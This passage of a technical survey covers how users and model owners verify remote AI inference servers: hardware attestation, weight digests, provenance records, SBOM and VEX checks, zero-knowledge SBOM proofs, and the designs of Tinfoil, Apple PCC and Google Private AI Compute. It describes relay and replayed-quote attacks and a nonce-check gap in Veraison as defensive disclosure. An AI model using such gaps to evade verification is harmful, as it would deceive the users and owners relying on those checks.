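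Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU also catches changes made along the way. However, Gan and Ghodsi assumed that the machine running Sentry could be trusted, so on a rented server the hashing program has to be on the measured disk. They didn't test a GPU in confidential mode or a model larger than 8.6 gigabytes. Sentry's digest also differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so the publisher would have to issue both. If an inference server merges or compresses the weights as it loads them, the digest has to be computed before that step.

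### Where the weights came from

A correct digest identifies the weights but doesn't show what data or code produced them. Three research systems try to connect the two.

Atlas, from Intel, runs each stage of a model's development on protected hardware. A program there hashes all of the stage's inputs and outputs. It signs these digests together with Intel TDX evidence about the machine, using a key made inside the protected environment. The signed record also contains digests of the records for the stage's inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

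Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two kinds of small language model, BERT and a reranker (a model that sorts search results). Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, and caching cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these results preliminary. Atlas also lacked full support for GPU attestation, a serious gap because large models train on GPUs.

TAIBOM (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a data format. It has separate signed entries for training data, training code, weights, configuration and the finished inference system, with links between them. Each code entry refers to an SBOM, so if someone finds a flaw in a library used for training, they can search for the models trained with it. An SBOM of the inference server would list only the libraries used for serving.

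Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks, such as declaring training data and detecting tampering. They compared only features, with no timings or simulated attacks, so the results show what TAIBOM can express but not how well it works. One of the tasks is detecting poisoned data, but a hash reveals only changes made after somebody signed the data, so data poisoned before signing will still match its hash.

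One proposal for very large datasets is to hash a sample of the blocks. This would detect widespread corruption but would probably miss a small, deliberate change. If an attacker alters one of a million blocks and the verifier checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding the altered block is about 0.1%.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on the training platform to record training accurately. Customers can upload data, a starting model and settings, but not their own code. The platform trains the model in a fixed TensorFlow workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. Customers therefore can't misreport which files were used in training.

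In timing tests, producing the signed list took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest run and 0.2% of the longest. A much larger model would take longer to hash.

| System | What it binds together | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Each stage's inputs, outputs and machine, in a chain | Intel's hardware and the log's operator | Under 8% extra training time |
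| TAIBOM | Signed entries for data, code, weights and configuration | Everyone who signs an entry | None measured |
| AIBoMGen | One training run's inputs, settings and outputs | The training platform and its signing key | Under 0.4 seconds per run |

Atlas offers the strongest evidence of the three because it uses hardware attestation to verify the software that made the record. AIBoMGen would be easier to adopt, but anyone who stole the platform's key could forge a list for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding protected hardware later, which would also make it safer to accept customers' own training code.

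For the example server, any of these records would help only if its weights digest matched the one in the server's evidence. Qwen3.5-9B's publisher would also have to produce the record, since nobody can reconstruct it from the finished weights.

### The same weights can behave differently

Two servers with identical weights can give very different answers, and adapters are only one reason. The operator can use the system prompt, text placed before the user's message, to instruct the model to promote a product or avoid a subject. Sampling settings control how the server picks each word from the model's predictions. Inference server options can shorten the model's input, compress its weights or turn on logging.

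TAIBOM's configuration entry comes closest to covering these, because it is signed and linked to both the weights and the inference system. A CycloneDX list can also include data files with their hashes. The example server's builder could handle the settings like this:

| Setting | How to list it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | As a separate model component, with its own hash and a link to the base model | Include it in the signed manifest, and turn off loading of other adapters |
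| System prompt | As a data file with a hash, and the full text if it isn't secret | Store it on the measured disk, or extend a register with its digest before the server starts |
| Sampling settings | As a configuration file with a hash | Store the defaults and any limits on the measured disk |
| Serving options | As a file containing the complete start command and environment variables | Put the command in the measured start-up script, and ignore options from outside |

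A system prompt that changes every day would be inconvenient to build into the image. Instead, a measured program could extend a run-time register with the digest of each new version before using that version. The event log would then show every version since the server started. If the prompt is secret, a user would see only that it had changed, and would need an auditor who had read the new version to say whether it was acceptable.

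Sampling settings are harder to check because users can often choose their own with each request. Measuring the defaults doesn't show which settings produced an answer, so the server would have to return the settings it used with the answer and sign both. An operator may also add the system prompt or change the sampling settings on a separate gateway before the request reaches the protected server. The server's measurements would still be correct but wouldn't show the change. To prevent this, the user's software has to encrypt the request so that only the measured server can read it.

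## How does a verifier decide whether to accept the machine?

Before the user's software encrypts a prompt for the example server, it has to decide whether to accept the server. The evidence includes two signed hardware reports, an event log, reference values from several suppliers, a build statement and an SBOM. The order of the checks matters, because the verifier can't rely on some items until it has checked others. For example, it can't rely on the event log until it has confirmed that a genuine processor signed the registers the log explains.

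### The checks in order

Suppose the verifier is a program on the user's laptop, and the server's builder has published an SBOM and a joint build statement. The procedure is then:

1. *Ask for fresh evidence.* The verifier sends a new nonce. The server returns the processor's report, the GPU's report, the event log and the kernel command line.
2. *Check the certificates.* The verifier follows one chain to Intel's root and the other to NVIDIA's, and confirms that neither company has revoked any of the certificates.
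3. *Check the signatures and the nonce.* Only after this can the verifier believe anything else in the reports. It then rejects a machine with debugging on, or with a TDX module below the minimum version.
4. *Check the connection.* The processor's report must identify the encryption key of the connection that the user is about to use.
5. *Replay the event log.* The result must equal the signed run-time registers.
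6. *Match the reference values.* The verifier compares OVMF, the kernel, the RAM disk and the command line with the builder's values, the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's manifests, and the weights' digest with the publisher's.
7. *Fetch the SBOM.* The verifier checks the build statement's signature and accepts only an SBOM with the digest given there.
8. *Look up the components.* The verifier searches vulnerability databases for each one.
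9. *Apply the policy.* The user, or somebody the user trusts, has decided in advance which problems are serious enough to refuse the machine.
10. *Act.* The user's software sends the prompt. An owner of secret weights would instead release the decryption key.

Step 4 prevents a *relay attack*. A dishonest operator could forward the nonce to a genuine server and pass back its report, while the user's encrypted connection ends at another machine that copies prompts. All the other checks would succeed. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public review draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, therefore require the report to contain a commitment to the connection's public key. They also want the GPU's nonce to depend on the same key. The example server could use:

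GPU nonce = SHA-256(connection key ‖ nonce)

processor's user data = SHA-512(GPU report ‖ connection key ‖ nonce)

The user's software recomputes both values with the key it sees on its own connection. The private half of that key must stay inside the virtual machine, so the verifier also relies on the measured software to create and keep it there.

### Correct hashes and a vulnerable decoder

Suppose researchers announce on 3 December that a crafted image lets an attacker run code through version 2.5.0 of the JPEG2000 decoder in the invented SBOM. The next day, a verifier checks a server that still runs the image of 30 November:

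| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates, signatures, nonce and connection key | Pass |
| Event log | Replays to the signed registers |
| Firmware, kernel, RAM disk, command line and disk | Match the release of 30 November |
| GPU and weights | Match |
| SBOM | Has the digest in the build statement |
| Vulnerability data | Critical flaw in decoder 2.5.0 |
| Decision | Refuse |

The operator has done nothing dishonest. The server runs exactly what its builder released, and the builder released it before anybody knew about the flaw.

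The invented SBOM gives only a name and version for the decoder, so a program that searches the databases only by package URL would find no match and accept the server. A careful verifier counts a component without a usable identifier as unchecked and searches for it by name.

A verifier could also follow MITRE's draft exactly and accept this server. Spina and colleagues define a "dependency audit", which confirms that every listed component is present at the stated version and that the machine has loaded nothing unlisted. Comparing the list with a vulnerability database is optional.

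The verifier can refuse vulnerable libraries directly on servers that measure each file as it loads. *Attestable Audit* describes policies that reject particular file digests in the IMA log, such as the digests of library versions with severe flaws. The decoder in the example has no file of its own, so the policy would have to reject the digest of the image library that contains it.

### When a listed flaw doesn't matter

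A vulnerable component doesn't always make the server vulnerable. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable way for a supplier to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a particular product. A VEX statement gives one of four statuses:

- *Not affected*, with a reason, for example that the product never runs the vulnerable code.
- *Affected*, usually with advice on what to do.
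- *Fixed*, which also covers a fix copied into an old version.
- *Under investigation*.

Suppose the example server handles only text, and its start-up script turns off image input. The builder could then publish a "not affected" statement, on the grounds that no user can get an image to the decoder. Ordinarily a customer has to trust the supplier on such a claim. Here the script is on the measured disk, so the verifier can open its own copy of the disk and confirm that the setting is there. Somebody still has to confirm that the setting blocks every route to the decoder.

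Other reasons are harder to check. If the builder states that vLLM never calls the faulty function, the verifier has to analyze the code or trust whoever did. VEX statements therefore need signatures, and the policy has to specify whose signatures count, because an operator who can excuse flaws in its own software without giving a checkable reason can get a server accepted whatever flaws it has.

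A policy of refusing every server with a known flaw would probably refuse all of them, since a real inference container holds hundreds of components. A more workable policy might look like this:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A remote attacker can run code, and no accepted VEX statement rules it out | Refuse |
| The same, but the supplier is still investigating | Refuse for confidential prompts |
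| A serious flaw that needs access to the machine | Accept for seven days, then refuse |
| Anything else | Accept and record |

The seven days are arbitrary, and a hospital would choose differently from somebody asking for recipes.

### A verifier that accepted old evidence

A faulty verifier can accept a machine that it should refuse, even if the evidence isn't forged. Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that follows the roles in RFC 9334 and has a separate "scheme" for each kind of evidence. Sokolov ran evidence from a software TPM through Veraison and found that one of its schemes never checks the nonce (*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, 2026).

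Sokolov's test covered four registers. He extended three with stand-ins for firmware, a bootloader and a kernel, and the fourth with the digest of a record of an AI agent's action. He gave Veraison the TPM's public key and the expected digest of the registers. Veraison returned "affirming" for good evidence and "contraindicated" both when he changed the record and when he flipped one byte of the signed data.

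Veraison creates a nonce for each session, and the TPM includes it in the quote, but Veraison's scheme for verifying the quote checks only the signature and the register digest, so it doesn't reject old quotes. An attacker who captured one good quote could reuse it until the key or the reference value changed, whatever the machine was running by then. Worse, Veraison copies the session's nonce into its signed result, which makes it look as though the nonce had been checked.

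Sokolov then read the source code of four other schemes. The other TPM scheme had the same gap, although he didn't run it. The three schemes for Arm and AMD platforms all compared the nonce. He didn't report on a scheme for Intel TDX, so the audit doesn't show how Veraison would treat the example server.

The fix adds one line, which passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy, which compares that nonce with the session's. With both in place, Veraison rated the same quote "affirming" in its own session and "contraindicated" in a later one. Using a software TPM doesn't weaken the finding much, because the scheme would skip the check for a hardware TPM too.

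Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. That change doesn't include the policy, so it may not close the gap by itself. Operators can check whether the gap remains by submitting yesterday's evidence to their own verifier, which takes a few minutes.

Veraison rejected the altered record overall but gave the software a score of 33, which is a warning in the standard vocabulary. A relying party that read only this score might still accept the machine. Sokolov left this as a question for the maintainers.

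### Updates and withdrawn approval

When the builder releases a new image with a corrected decoder, the verifier needs the image's reference values before any server starts running it. Otherwise the verifier rejects a server running the safer image, the kind of false alarm that is a problem in continuous attestation. The verifier also has to accept both the old and the new values for a while, since an operator with many servers can't restart them all at once.

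| | Routine update | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new image starts | Builder publishes its values, SBOM and build statement | The same, in a hurry |
| While servers restart | Verifier accepts both images for a few days | Verifier accepts only the new one |
| Afterwards | Verifier removes the old values | Already done |
| Main cost | Old, minor flaws stay in service a little longer | The service may stop until new servers are ready |

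The verifier has to remove the old values eventually. Otherwise, an operator could go back to the vulnerable image months later and still pass. A minimum version number prevents the same rollback in firmware.

Withdrawing approval takes effect only at the next check. Spina and colleagues recommend collecting run-time evidence every 60 seconds by default, and treating a machine as failed if it sends none for twice that long. A relying party can also request an immediate check, for instance after news of an attack. A failure cancels any unexpired approval, and a restarted machine must be verified again from the start.

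Resuming an old encrypted connection can undermine these limits, because the user's software skips the full exchange to save time and relies on the old evidence. The MITRE draft suggests that the ability to resume should expire no later than the next attestation, or that the software should ask for the server's current status before resuming. It also rules out a faster mode that sends data with the first message, because an attacker can replay that data to another server.

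A model owner has more reason than a user to be strict when first accepting a machine. A user who later withdraws approval can stop sending prompts, although the server may still hold earlier ones. A model owner who has released a decryption key can't take it back, and the weights are already in the server's memory. The owner can refuse the key at the next restart, but that protects the weights only from then on.

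Sometimes the flaw is in the processor's firmware. The manufacturer then issues an update and revokes the old version, and machines without the update fail at the early steps. Hardware-signed build certificates from the old version also fail. *Attestable Audit* points out that the builder has to repeat the build on updated hardware. If the build is reproducible, the new certificate contains the same measurement and the running servers can stay up. Otherwise, the measurement changes and the operator has to replace every server.

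### What each party can check

The user in the procedure above could do everything because the builder published everything. Most services disclose less. Spina and colleagues describe four parties and the evidence that each would normally see:

| Evidence | Cloud provider | Tenant who rents the virtual machine | Developer who runs the service | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's report | Full | Full | Full | Through the connection |
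| Firmware versions | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| GPU's report | No | No | Full | Through the connection, if combined with the processor's |
| Virtual machine image | No | Full | Full | No |
| Container digests | No | No | Full | No |
| SBOM and software signatures | No | No | Full | No |
| Files loaded after boot | No | No | Full | No |
| Overall verdict | No | Signed | Signed | Current status |

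The cloud provider sees little by design. The end user's limited view is more troubling, because the user can confirm that the hardware is genuine but has to rely on somebody else's verdict about vLLM, the decoder and everything else in the SBOM. If the user's main worry is the developer, that verdict isn't worth much unless the program that produced it is public and measured.

In MITRE's design, the verifier runs inside the protected environment or next to it and sends out only a signed result. This keeps the raw evidence private and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory for inspection, but the user then has to verify the verifier itself.

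Under the draft's rules, the platform's supplier sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring tools, and a tenant can't override them. This is useful for companies that worry about their own staff, because an employee with permission to deploy software can't approve a doctored kernel.

Parties also differ in whom they will trust. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that leads directly to the chip maker's root certificate from evidence that passes through a service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. They expect end users to accept only the direct kind by default. On the example server, such a user would check the GPU's certificates on the laptop instead of using NVIDIA's remote service.

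### MITRE's controls for AI

The draft adds seven controls for AI workloads to its ordinary checks:

- *Weights.* The server checks the weights' integrity as it decrypts them, which avoids a separate hash of a very large file at boot.
- *Origin of the model.* The publisher signs a manifest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration.
- *Outside documents.* A signed list names the databases and document collections that the model may consult.
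- *Connections to those documents.* A monitor checks at run time that the server contacts only the sources on that list.
- *Guardrails.* The machine measures system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when it loads them.
- *Behaviour of the inference server.* A monitor compares its system calls and network connections with an expected profile.
- *Changes in the model's answers.* An outside service can report a drift in the outputs, but the draft doesn't yet define a format for this evidence.

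The first control suits secret weights better than the example's public ones. Successful decryption shows that the file came from someone who held the key, who may be the operator. A user who wants to know which model is running still needs a digest to compare with the publisher's. The draft recommends recording a digest, which brings back some of the hashing.

The guardrail control is the most useful addition for users because it covers the system prompt, but it detects only that a file has changed. The framework does not cover prompt injection, in which text given to the model contains hidden instructions, or the poisoning of training data.

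None of this has test results behind it yet. The authors plan an open-source reference implementation after the review.

### Proving something about a hidden list

Many companies won't publish their SBOMs because attackers could use the component list to look for old flaws, and competitors could learn about suppliers and future products. A company can instead hide only the sensitive parts. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes Petra, a system that encrypts selected entries and lets different readers decrypt different ones. A hash tree lets readers check that nobody has altered the hidden entries. Anyone checking a hidden component for flaws must still be allowed to read its entry, and Petra doesn't test whether the original list was complete or accurate.

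A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) uses one to prove that every component on a hidden list comes from an official package registry and complies with a policy.

VeriSBOM needs two public hash trees. The registry's tree has a leaf for each version of each package. An auditor's tree has the same shape, with a 1 where that version complies and a 0 where it doesn't. For every hidden component, the vendor proves that the component is in the registry's tree and that the auditor's tree has a 1 in the same position. The proof reveals neither the component nor the position.

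The auditor's software also carries bad marks upward. If L(*p*) is 1 when package *p* itself complies, and *p* depends on *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, then its final mark is

C(*p*) = L(*p*) × C(*d*₁) × … × C(*d*ₙ)

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so marking the decoder as vulnerable makes the image library and vLLM fail too. The auditor then publishes a new root, and the vendor's old proof no longer passes. After replacing the decoder, the vendor can create a new proof that passes.

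Each proof was about 13 kilobytes and took 80 to 95 milliseconds to check on an ordinary laptop, however long the list. Creating a proof took 4.1 seconds for 11 components and 13.6 seconds for 60. If that trend continues, 300 components would take about a minute. The tests used Rust and C packages, so a model server would need a similar tree for Python's package index.

Two details would need work before anyone relied on this. Castiglione and colleagues describe one leaf per version, but their formula computes a leaf's position from the package's name alone, so the safe and vulnerable versions would have the same position. Every new package also changes the registry's root. On a busy registry, vendors would have to renew their proofs constantly, or verifiers would have to accept slightly old roots and learn about new flaws late.

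*TrustBOM* (Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vendor can prove that its software does not contain particular packages. The vendor hashes each component's package URL with SHA-256 and uses the result as a position in a tree with 2²⁵⁶ leaves. It puts a 1 at each of these positions, leaves the rest at 0, and publishes the root on a blockchain. A customer then sends a list of unwanted packages, and the vendor proves that the position for each one holds a 0.

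The cost depends on the customer's list and not on the SBOM. Each unwanted package took about 0.9 seconds on an NVIDIA L4 GPU. The researchers estimate these costs for whole ecosystems:

| Ecosystem | Entries to rule out | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 6,125 | 92 minutes | $1.07 |
| PyPI (Python) | 17,594 | 4.4 hours | $3.08 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 214,233 | 53 hours | $37.49 |

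These figures look too low. The system matches exact package URLs, which normally include a version, and one flaw can affect many versions. The vLLM flaw that leaked a memory address, for example, was present from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, and the customer would have to list every affected release. The proofs are also large. At about 0.1 megabytes per entry, the PyPI proof would take nearly two gigabytes.

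A more basic weakness is that TrustBOM and VeriSBOM both depend on a complete list of components. The decoder in the invented SBOM has no package URL, so TrustBOM would have nothing to hash and would leave it out of the tree. The vendor could then honestly prove that the vulnerable decoder was absent from the tree, even though the SBOM lists it. A dishonest vendor can also omit a component from the list deliberately.

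Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. A customer who sends enough queries can gradually reconstruct the list, so vendors would have to limit queries. The proof also concerns a published list, while the vendor may run something else. The researchers suggest using hardware attestation to solve this second problem. One way to do this is to include the root of the hidden tree in the joint build statement, beside the expected measurements. A verifier would then know that the proof and the running server belong to the same build, if it trusted the build service or the build was attested.

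### Certifying private code

A customer may want to know something the SBOM doesn't list, such as whether an inference server with private source code contains obvious security mistakes. *Attestable Audit* proposes running an audit tool on the private code inside protected hardware, which then signs the result. The audit tool has to be public so that anyone can calculate its measurement.

The proposal combines this audit with an attested build, whose certificate ties the source and build settings to the finished program's measurement. Leaving out some private extra inputs, the audit certificate contains:

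(digest of source, digest of build settings, audit settings, verdict)

The customer's verifier gets the running server's measurement in the usual way. It checks that this measurement matches the one in the build certificate, and that both certificates give the same digests for the source and the build settings. If both checks pass, the server runs a program built from the source code that received the verdict. The customer learns the verdict and the audit settings, but sees none of the code.

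A developer could run twenty audits and show the customer only the favourable ones. The paper's remedy is for customers to specify in advance which audit they require. Customers also have to know how much the verdict shows, because a formal proof can establish a precise property, while a clean result from random testing means only that the test found nothing in the time allowed.

The same method could certify secret weights. The tool would run a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection, and sign the score together with the weights' digest. The inference server would report the digest of the weights it loaded, and the customer would check that the two digests match.

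So far there is only a small prototype. It checks a Python script's syntax, runs a security scanner called Bandit on it, and produces a signed certificate on Intel SGX. The paper gives no timings, and the prototype doesn't cover the chain from a running server back to its source.

| System | What the outsider learns | What stays hidden | What the outsider has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | The entries it may decrypt, and that nobody altered the rest | The other entries | The list was accurate when somebody made it |
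| VeriSBOM | Every listed component passed a policy | Names, versions and number of suppliers | The list is complete, and the registry and auditor are honest |
| TrustBOM | Certain packages aren't on the list | Everything else on the list | The list is complete and describes the running software |
| *Attestable Audit* | The verdict of a chosen tool | Source code and program | The hardware and the audit tool work correctly |

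### What an auditor or regulator gains

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, observes that an auditor's check of protected hardware is very similar to the check a user's app makes at the start of a session. AI companies already build such checks to sell privacy, so she hopes regulators could add a checklist to existing systems instead of demanding new ones. She notes that the software would have to be auditable without exposing proprietary techniques, and that companies need this for their commercial products too.

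A user cares about the server that is about to receive a prompt, while a regulator usually cares about all of a company's servers. A valid report covers only one machine, and the company could leave others out, so the regulator also needs an inventory from some other source.

Proofs about a hidden SBOM are of limited use to an authority that can demand the full SBOM, as European market surveillance authorities will be able to under the Cyber Resilience Act. With the full SBOM, the authority can search for flaws discovered later without asking again. It still needs evidence that the SBOM describes the software in service, which the measurements can supply.

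VeriSBOM suggests a different role for a public body that has no such power, or doesn't want to store thousands of confidential lists. The body could act as the auditor, mark the packages in a public registry once, and let every vendor prove compliance against the same tree. It would never see a vendor's list, but it also couldn't investigate anything its marks didn't cover.

Spina and colleagues propose recording each verdict in a public transparency log, so that an operator who hides a failure contradicts the record. An auditor who reads the log has to check what each verdict covered, because the MITRE draft lets a service switch off whole layers of checking, which then have no effect on the result. The service has to disclose which layers were active. A "pass" may cover the hardware, the software image and the running kernel, or the hardware alone.

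## How do working AI services do this?

Several companies run model servers that a user's phone or program can check before it sends a prompt. They all use signed hardware measurements, but they differ in who compares the measurements and in how much an outsider can learn about the measured software.

Tinfoil, which hosts open-weight models in confidential virtual machines, comes closest to the example server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. Google's Private AI Compute does much the same for Pixel phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service improves the phone's suggestions and lets the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages.

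### From a signed report to a weight disk

A Tinfoil user's program connects to a router, which passes each prompt to a server running the right model. The router and the model servers all run in confidential virtual machines. In its documentation, Tinfoil describes how the program checks the router:

1. It fetches the router's attestation report and follows the certificates to an AMD root certificate built into Tinfoil's client library.
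2. It fetches a signed file that gives the measurements the router should have. A GitHub workflow created this file when it built the release, signed it through Sigstore and entered it in Sigstore's transparency log.
3. It compares the measurement in the report with the one in the file.
4. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server's public key is the one in the report. If any check fails, it doesn't send the prompt.

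The router checks each model server in much the same way. A table compiled into the router assigns every model to one GitHub repository, so the router knows which release to compare with the server's report. A matching measurement then leads to the weights:

```text
launch measurement    covers      kernel command line
kernel command line   contains    SHA-256 of tinfoil-config.yml
tinfoil-config.yml    contains    dm-verity root hash of the weight disk
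root hash             covers      every block of the weights
```

The configuration file is public and specifies the system image, the containers and the model. When the server starts, it compares its copy of the file with the digest in the command line. dm-verity then checks the weights as vLLM reads them.

For a public model, anyone can recompute the root hash. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against the site's checksums. It then arranges them in a fixed layout and packs them into a read-only disk image with a hash tree. Tinfoil (2026) reports that building the image took five seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2.

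According to the same post, loading the weights from a fast drive took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it. The slowdown affects only start-up, because the model runs from GPU memory once loaded. Linux 6.19 improves these reads by roughly 35%, and the example server's kernel is newer than that.

A company that keeps its weights secret can build the disk itself. Its users will see the same root hash as long as the model stays the same, but they can't tell from the hash which model it is.

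### What a Tinfoil user doesn't check directly

The user's program checks only the router. For each model server, the router accepts the latest release in the model's repository, so Tinfoil can change the inference server or its settings without changing the router's measurement. The new release has to appear in the public log, but the user's program won't detect the change. A user can fetch the router's current list of model servers, which includes each one's release and expected measurement, and compare it with releases that somebody has reviewed. The list comes from inside the verified router, so the host can't alter it.

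The user also relies on the model server to check its own GPU. According to Tinfoil, the server runs NVIDIA's verification tool as it boots and stops if the GPU fails the check. The processor's measurement covers the software that makes this check, so the user doesn't need to see the GPU's report but has to trust the software to handle it correctly.

Tinfoil publishes the source code of all its security-critical components. Anyone can rebuild the system image byte for byte, which would reveal whether GitHub's build machine had altered it. A reviewer should also check that the configuration file identifies the containers by digest, not by tag.

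Some information leaves the protected machines on purpose. For billing, the router sends Tinfoil's ordinary servers a record of each request that includes the time, the model, the number of tokens and the customer's API key, but not the prompt or the answer. The billing system is closed source, but the code that writes these records is public and part of the router's measurement, so a reviewer can confirm what they contain.

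### Apple's list of permitted software

The original PCC servers use Apple's own chips, so Apple makes both the processor and the GPU. Each server runs a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system, without remote login or a general logging system. According to Apple's June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, a server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for that server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the chip, loads the list, and nobody can change the list while the server is running.

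Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers also block code that a program generates while running, such as the code vLLM can generate at startup. Apple could rule this out because it wrote its own inference software for PCC.

Apple enters the measurements of all Private Cloud Compute (PCC) code in a public transparency log. The user's own device compares each server's attested measurements with the log and encrypts requests only for servers that match a release. Apple also promised to publish the software images, tools for examining them, a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and the source code of some security-critical parts. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has since released tools, a virtual research lab and a detailed security guide.

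Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release's measurement to publish the image, or less if the relevant software updates come out sooner. A phone could therefore send data on 1 September to a release logged that day, which outsiders couldn't inspect until 30 November. Apple can't remove the log entry without detection, and the published image has to match the logged measurement, so a bad release would probably be discovered eventually, but possibly only after users' data had leaked.

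PCC makes it harder to single out one person's requests in the meantime. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, the request doesn't identify the user, and the device encrypts it so that only a few servers can read it. An attacker who controlled one server would get a small share of all requests and couldn't choose whose.

Apple protects the integrity of model files in the same way as code, but in its announcement it promises to publish measurements only for code. Apple also keeps its models private, so users have no original to compare them with. Users can be fairly confident that a server uses model files that Apple approved, but they can't tell whether Apple has recently replaced the model.

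PCC servers also accept some settings and files while running, according to a copy of the security guide's table of contents on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. A measurement of the code alone wouldn't show what those settings were.

One objection to Apple's system is that Apple makes the chip, certifies each server and writes the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's announcement, concludes that attestation gives users "only limited guarantees" because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". The review predates the release of any PCC code, but releasing code doesn't change who controls the keys. According to the announcement, before a server gets its certificate, Apple takes detailed images of its components and checks them again at the data centre, while an unaffiliated observer monitors the process. This gives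 users more protection against a tampered server than against Apple itself.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two changes that bear on Trail of Bits' objection. First, the software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must lead back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one company's stolen or misused key should not be enough to fake the evidence. Second, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. If outsiders can read that ledger, a regulator would have the inventory that a single machine's report can't provide.

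Apple's design also does more than most to guard against the host. It doesn't rely on the confidential virtual machine alone, because somebody who controls the host might still learn secrets through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Apple therefore treats the host's firmware and operating system as software that users have to trust, and applies its transparency rules to them too.

Apple decides which software these servers may run and promises to publish all of it. Some protections were missing at launch. Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year.

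### Google compares the measurements itself

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AMD confidential virtual machines handle requests before they reach the TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) describes system-level attestation that starts with the first code anyone can modify and extends to the operating system. Google checks the results against internal reference values.

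Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The reviewers, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone's software contains a Google public key, which it uses to set up the encrypted connection.
2. The private half of the key stays in a Google key service, which helps a server decrypt the data only if the server has a valid authorisation token.
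3. Borg Prime, the central system that assigns work across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

A successful connection from the phone therefore means that Google has accepted the server. With Apple's service, the phone can also match the server's software to a public release.

Google publishes digests of the service's application programs in a ledger before they handle any traffic. As of November 2025, it showed the programs and their source code to auditors but not to the public, so an outsider can see from the ledger that a program has changed, but not what changed. Google's description of the service doesn't mention an SBOM or a digest for Gemini's weights.

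### What the auditors found at Google

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report. They didn't assess the AMD platform or the phone apps. Of their 11 findings, they rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk findings were ways to exhaust a program's memory, and Google was fixing both. The third was a timing attack that might link a request to a person. Google replied that traffic from many users makes such links difficult to establish.

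Some of the smaller observations matter more for verification:

- *A check that could succeed with no evidence.* A function in the library for attested connections returned success if no attestation had succeeded. Anderson and colleagues didn't expect this to happen in normal use, but they called the function fragile and suggested that it return a failure instead.
- *A misleading tool.* The program for looking up log entries printed its input unchanged, so the reviewers could make it display a fake entry as valid. Google told them that it had corrected this.
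- *Unverified signing keys.* Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to confirm that a signing key was genuine. An auditor who followed them would have accepted a signature from an attacker's key.
- *Settings outside the log.* The reviewers couldn't immediately tell whether some programs used configuration packages that the log didn't track.

In some places the reviewers had to trust what Google showed or told them. To test whether a crash would expose prompts, for example, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs. None of the crashes produced a memory dump, but the crash tool still showed the programs' error output, which could contain user data. Google replied that its systems remove such data and that automated tests check the removal for mistakes.

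Only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised the service's components. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a malicious employee but not against Google as a whole, which could have Borg Prime approve a server that copies prompts. They consider this unavoidable, because whoever builds the AI chip could always add a way to extract data. They are right about the hardware, and the same is true of PCC on Apple's chips. But this hardware risk is no reason a phone can't compare the server's software with a public list, as Apple's devices do.

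### Secret weights on a customer's machine

In these services, users send their data to someone else's servers. An NVIDIA reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, covers the reverse case, in which a company with secret weights lets customers run its model on their own hardware. In that case, the model's owner is the one who needs evidence.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The operator configures the customer's hardware and starts the virtual machine. Once a verifier has accepted the evidence from the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine, a key service gives the virtual machine the key.

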